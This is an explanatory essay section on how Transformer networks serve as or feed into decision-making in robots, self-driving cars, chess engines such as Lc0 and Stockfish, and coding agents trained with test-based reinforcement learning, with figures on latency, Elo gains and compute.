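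Splitting π0 into a fast part and a slow part on Thor only raises its rate from 19 to 28 passes a second, because the fast part still processes the image and runs ten flow-matching steps. Helix's System 1 is smaller, and Figure trained it with ordinary regression, which doesn't need flow-matching steps.

The amount of data the layers send each other also matters. If π0's language model runs on a server and its action expert on the robot, the robot has to download the language model's keys and values, which takes 44 milliseconds over fast Wi-Fi and 258 over 5G. Jiang and colleagues found that splitting the model this way was often slower than running all of it on the robot. Helix passes only a single vector between its two networks.

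### Cars

Cars have similar problems, but move faster. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in the 256 milliseconds that the nine-billion-parameter robot model would need on Thor.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has described a research model and outlined its working system. The research model, EMMA (2024), is built on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images and writes the car's planned path as text. Its developers acknowledged that it could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and took a lot of computation. The working system, which Waymo described in December 2025, has a fast network that merges camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Waymo trains large teacher models and then trains smaller ones to imitate them for use in the car, so a large Transformer can influence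 how the car drives without running in it.

The driving system Tesla described in 2021 combined several kinds of network. A convolutional network processed each camera's images, a Transformer merged the eight views into one map, and a recurrent network remembered parts of the road that had gone out of sight. Tesla has since replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a network trained end to end, but it hasn't published that network's design. These accounts show attention being used to combine views and interpret scenes, but they don't include a test of whether a network that uses attention chooses better actions than another network would.

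### Chess, where the switch has a measured result

Chess offers better evidence because one project changed its network's architecture and measured the effect. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, combined a convolutional network with a tree search. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses the probabilities to choose which lines to explore and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game, which makes the next search stronger.

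Volunteers rebuilt this system as Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0. In its convolutional networks, each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on a1 reaches h8 only after seven layers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) grew out of the project's attempt to replace these networks. Its Transformer has one token for each of the 64 squares and can connect any two squares in one layer.

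Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) records the change network by network. The last column shows how much stronger each network was than the convolutional T78 when it played its top-ranked move without search. The difference is measured in Elo points, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Billion operations per position | Elo gain over T78 |
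|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78, convolutional | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | — |
| BT1, Transformer | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | 13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | 123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | 179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | 270 |

The first Transformer was barely stronger than T78 but needed less than half the computation. The biggest step came with BT2, which had more attention heads and a component called smolgen. Smolgen compresses the whole board into a small vector and uses it to compute an extra score for every pair of squares, which the network adds to the attention scores before the softmax. This lets a head favour squares a knight's move apart, or weaken distant connections when pawns block the board. Smolgen gives the network a stronger inductive bias than a plain Transformer has, because it makes such patterns easy to learn without directly encoding how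 pieces move.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested the finished design, with smolgen under a new name. Without search, their 191-million-parameter Transformer beat a convolutional network of nearly equal size by 278 points. With search, the gain was smaller but still over 100 points, presumably because search corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes. For comparison, Monroe and colleagues estimate that the rival engine Stockfish improved by about 46 points in 14 months.

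This comparison isn't quite matched, because the Transformer learned from games that a strong Leela network played in 2024, while the convolutional network, which matches T78 in size and computation, may have learned from weaker ones. Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the program that plays the training games matters far more than the type of network it uses. Monroe also wrote Lc0's account of the change. Still, the gain is large, and the team had to rebuild its main component to get it.

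Attention's ability to use long histories has little to do with this result. The current position, with a few details such as castling rights, contains everything the rules require. The network also receives the seven previous positions, which helped a related model predict human players' moves. Giving that model 31 previous positions instead of seven did not improve its predictions.

### Stockfish's small network

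Stockfish reaches a similar level of play with a small network that has no attention. In its basic form, the first layer adds up one stored vector for each feature of the position, such as a white knight on f3. When the knight moves, the program subtracts one vector and adds another instead of recalculating the sum. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the last hand-written evaluation rules, leaving evaluation to neural networks.

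The network's speed allows a very deep search. The Stockfish project says version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. At 7.6 billion operations per position, BT4 would need 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second to match that rate, which is the full theoretical speed of about 2,200 B100 chips.

Leela beat Stockfish to win the TCEC Cup 11, a knockout tournament, and finished ahead of it in two other events. Stockfish has done better in long matches. In the TCEC Season 23 final, Leela lost 19 pairs of games and won 2. For Seasons 24 and 25, after the move to Transformers, the Lc0 project reports 9 lost and 5 won. So a better network doesn't guarantee a better player if a network that needs less computation allows more search.

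The two engines are also connected, because the Stockfish project trained version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Since Leela's best networks are Transformers, Stockfish has probably learned much of its judgement from one. Waymo uses its teacher models in a similar way.

### Software agents

Software agents are the clearest case of a Transformer serving as the policy itself. OpenAI's computer-using agent, released in January 2025, receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's coding model codex-1, released in May 2025, is a version of the o3 language model trained by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. In both cases the language model chooses the actions directly, without a smaller controller.

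This works partly because the actions are already text. Unlike a robot's joint angles, a command that searches a folder or changes a line of code looks much like the code and instructions in the model's pretraining data, and so does the computer's reply.

Delay also matters much less. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs two seconds for a 100-token command, which is 2,000 times System 0's deadline. But a file doesn't change while the model writes, and many mistakes can be undone. The model can also use the time to write out intermediate steps. Delay matters more when other people are editing the same files or a web page expires.

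Rewards are easy to compute for many programming tasks because a program can run the project's tests. Suppose the model makes four attempts to fix a bug and one passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in the others, with a weight of 0.25 each. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works roughly like this. It needs no value network, so it avoids the errors that arise when a network learns from its own predictions.

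The method needs some successful attempts to learn from, and pretraining makes them likely enough to occur. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the task in one attempt out of a thousand, the chance is 1.6 per cent. An untrained Transformer would almost never write a working program by chance, so pretraining contributes at least as much to these agents' success as their architecture does.

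Attention suits agents because they may need the exact wording of an error message they saw an hour earlier. But a session of 200 steps with 1,000 tokens each would need about 43 gigabytes of stored keys and values in Nanbeige 4.3, which uses full attention, and about 5.5 gigabytes in the mostly recurrent Kimi K3. Amazon's hybrid versions of Qwen3 also performed nearly as well as the Transformer on coding and tool use. The success of agents is therefore good evidence that pretrained language models work as policies, but weaker evidence that they need attention in every layer.

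### Hidden designs and inherited ones

The public doesn't know which network makes the final decision in several of these systems, including System 0 and Gemini Robotics 2. Google's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 doesn't give its control rates or network design. Anyone counting Transformers in working systems would have to leave these out or guess.

When developers explain their choice of architecture, the reason is often practical. Figure presents the simplicity of its standard architectures as an advantage, and it used an existing open model for System 2 so it didn't have to pretrain one. This doesn't show that Figure tried other designs and found them worse.

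Later progress can come from data while the architecture stays the same. In September 2026 Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes the robot had never seen. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset, raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent without any practice in those homes. The architecture, task data and training method were unchanged. These are the company's own figures.

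An engine can keep its inherited design even when it is heavily tested. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. Most of these tests are of small changes to the existing engine. A Transformer would need a different search, different hardware and years of tuning before it could pass such a test, and the volunteers who wanted to take that approach built Leela instead.
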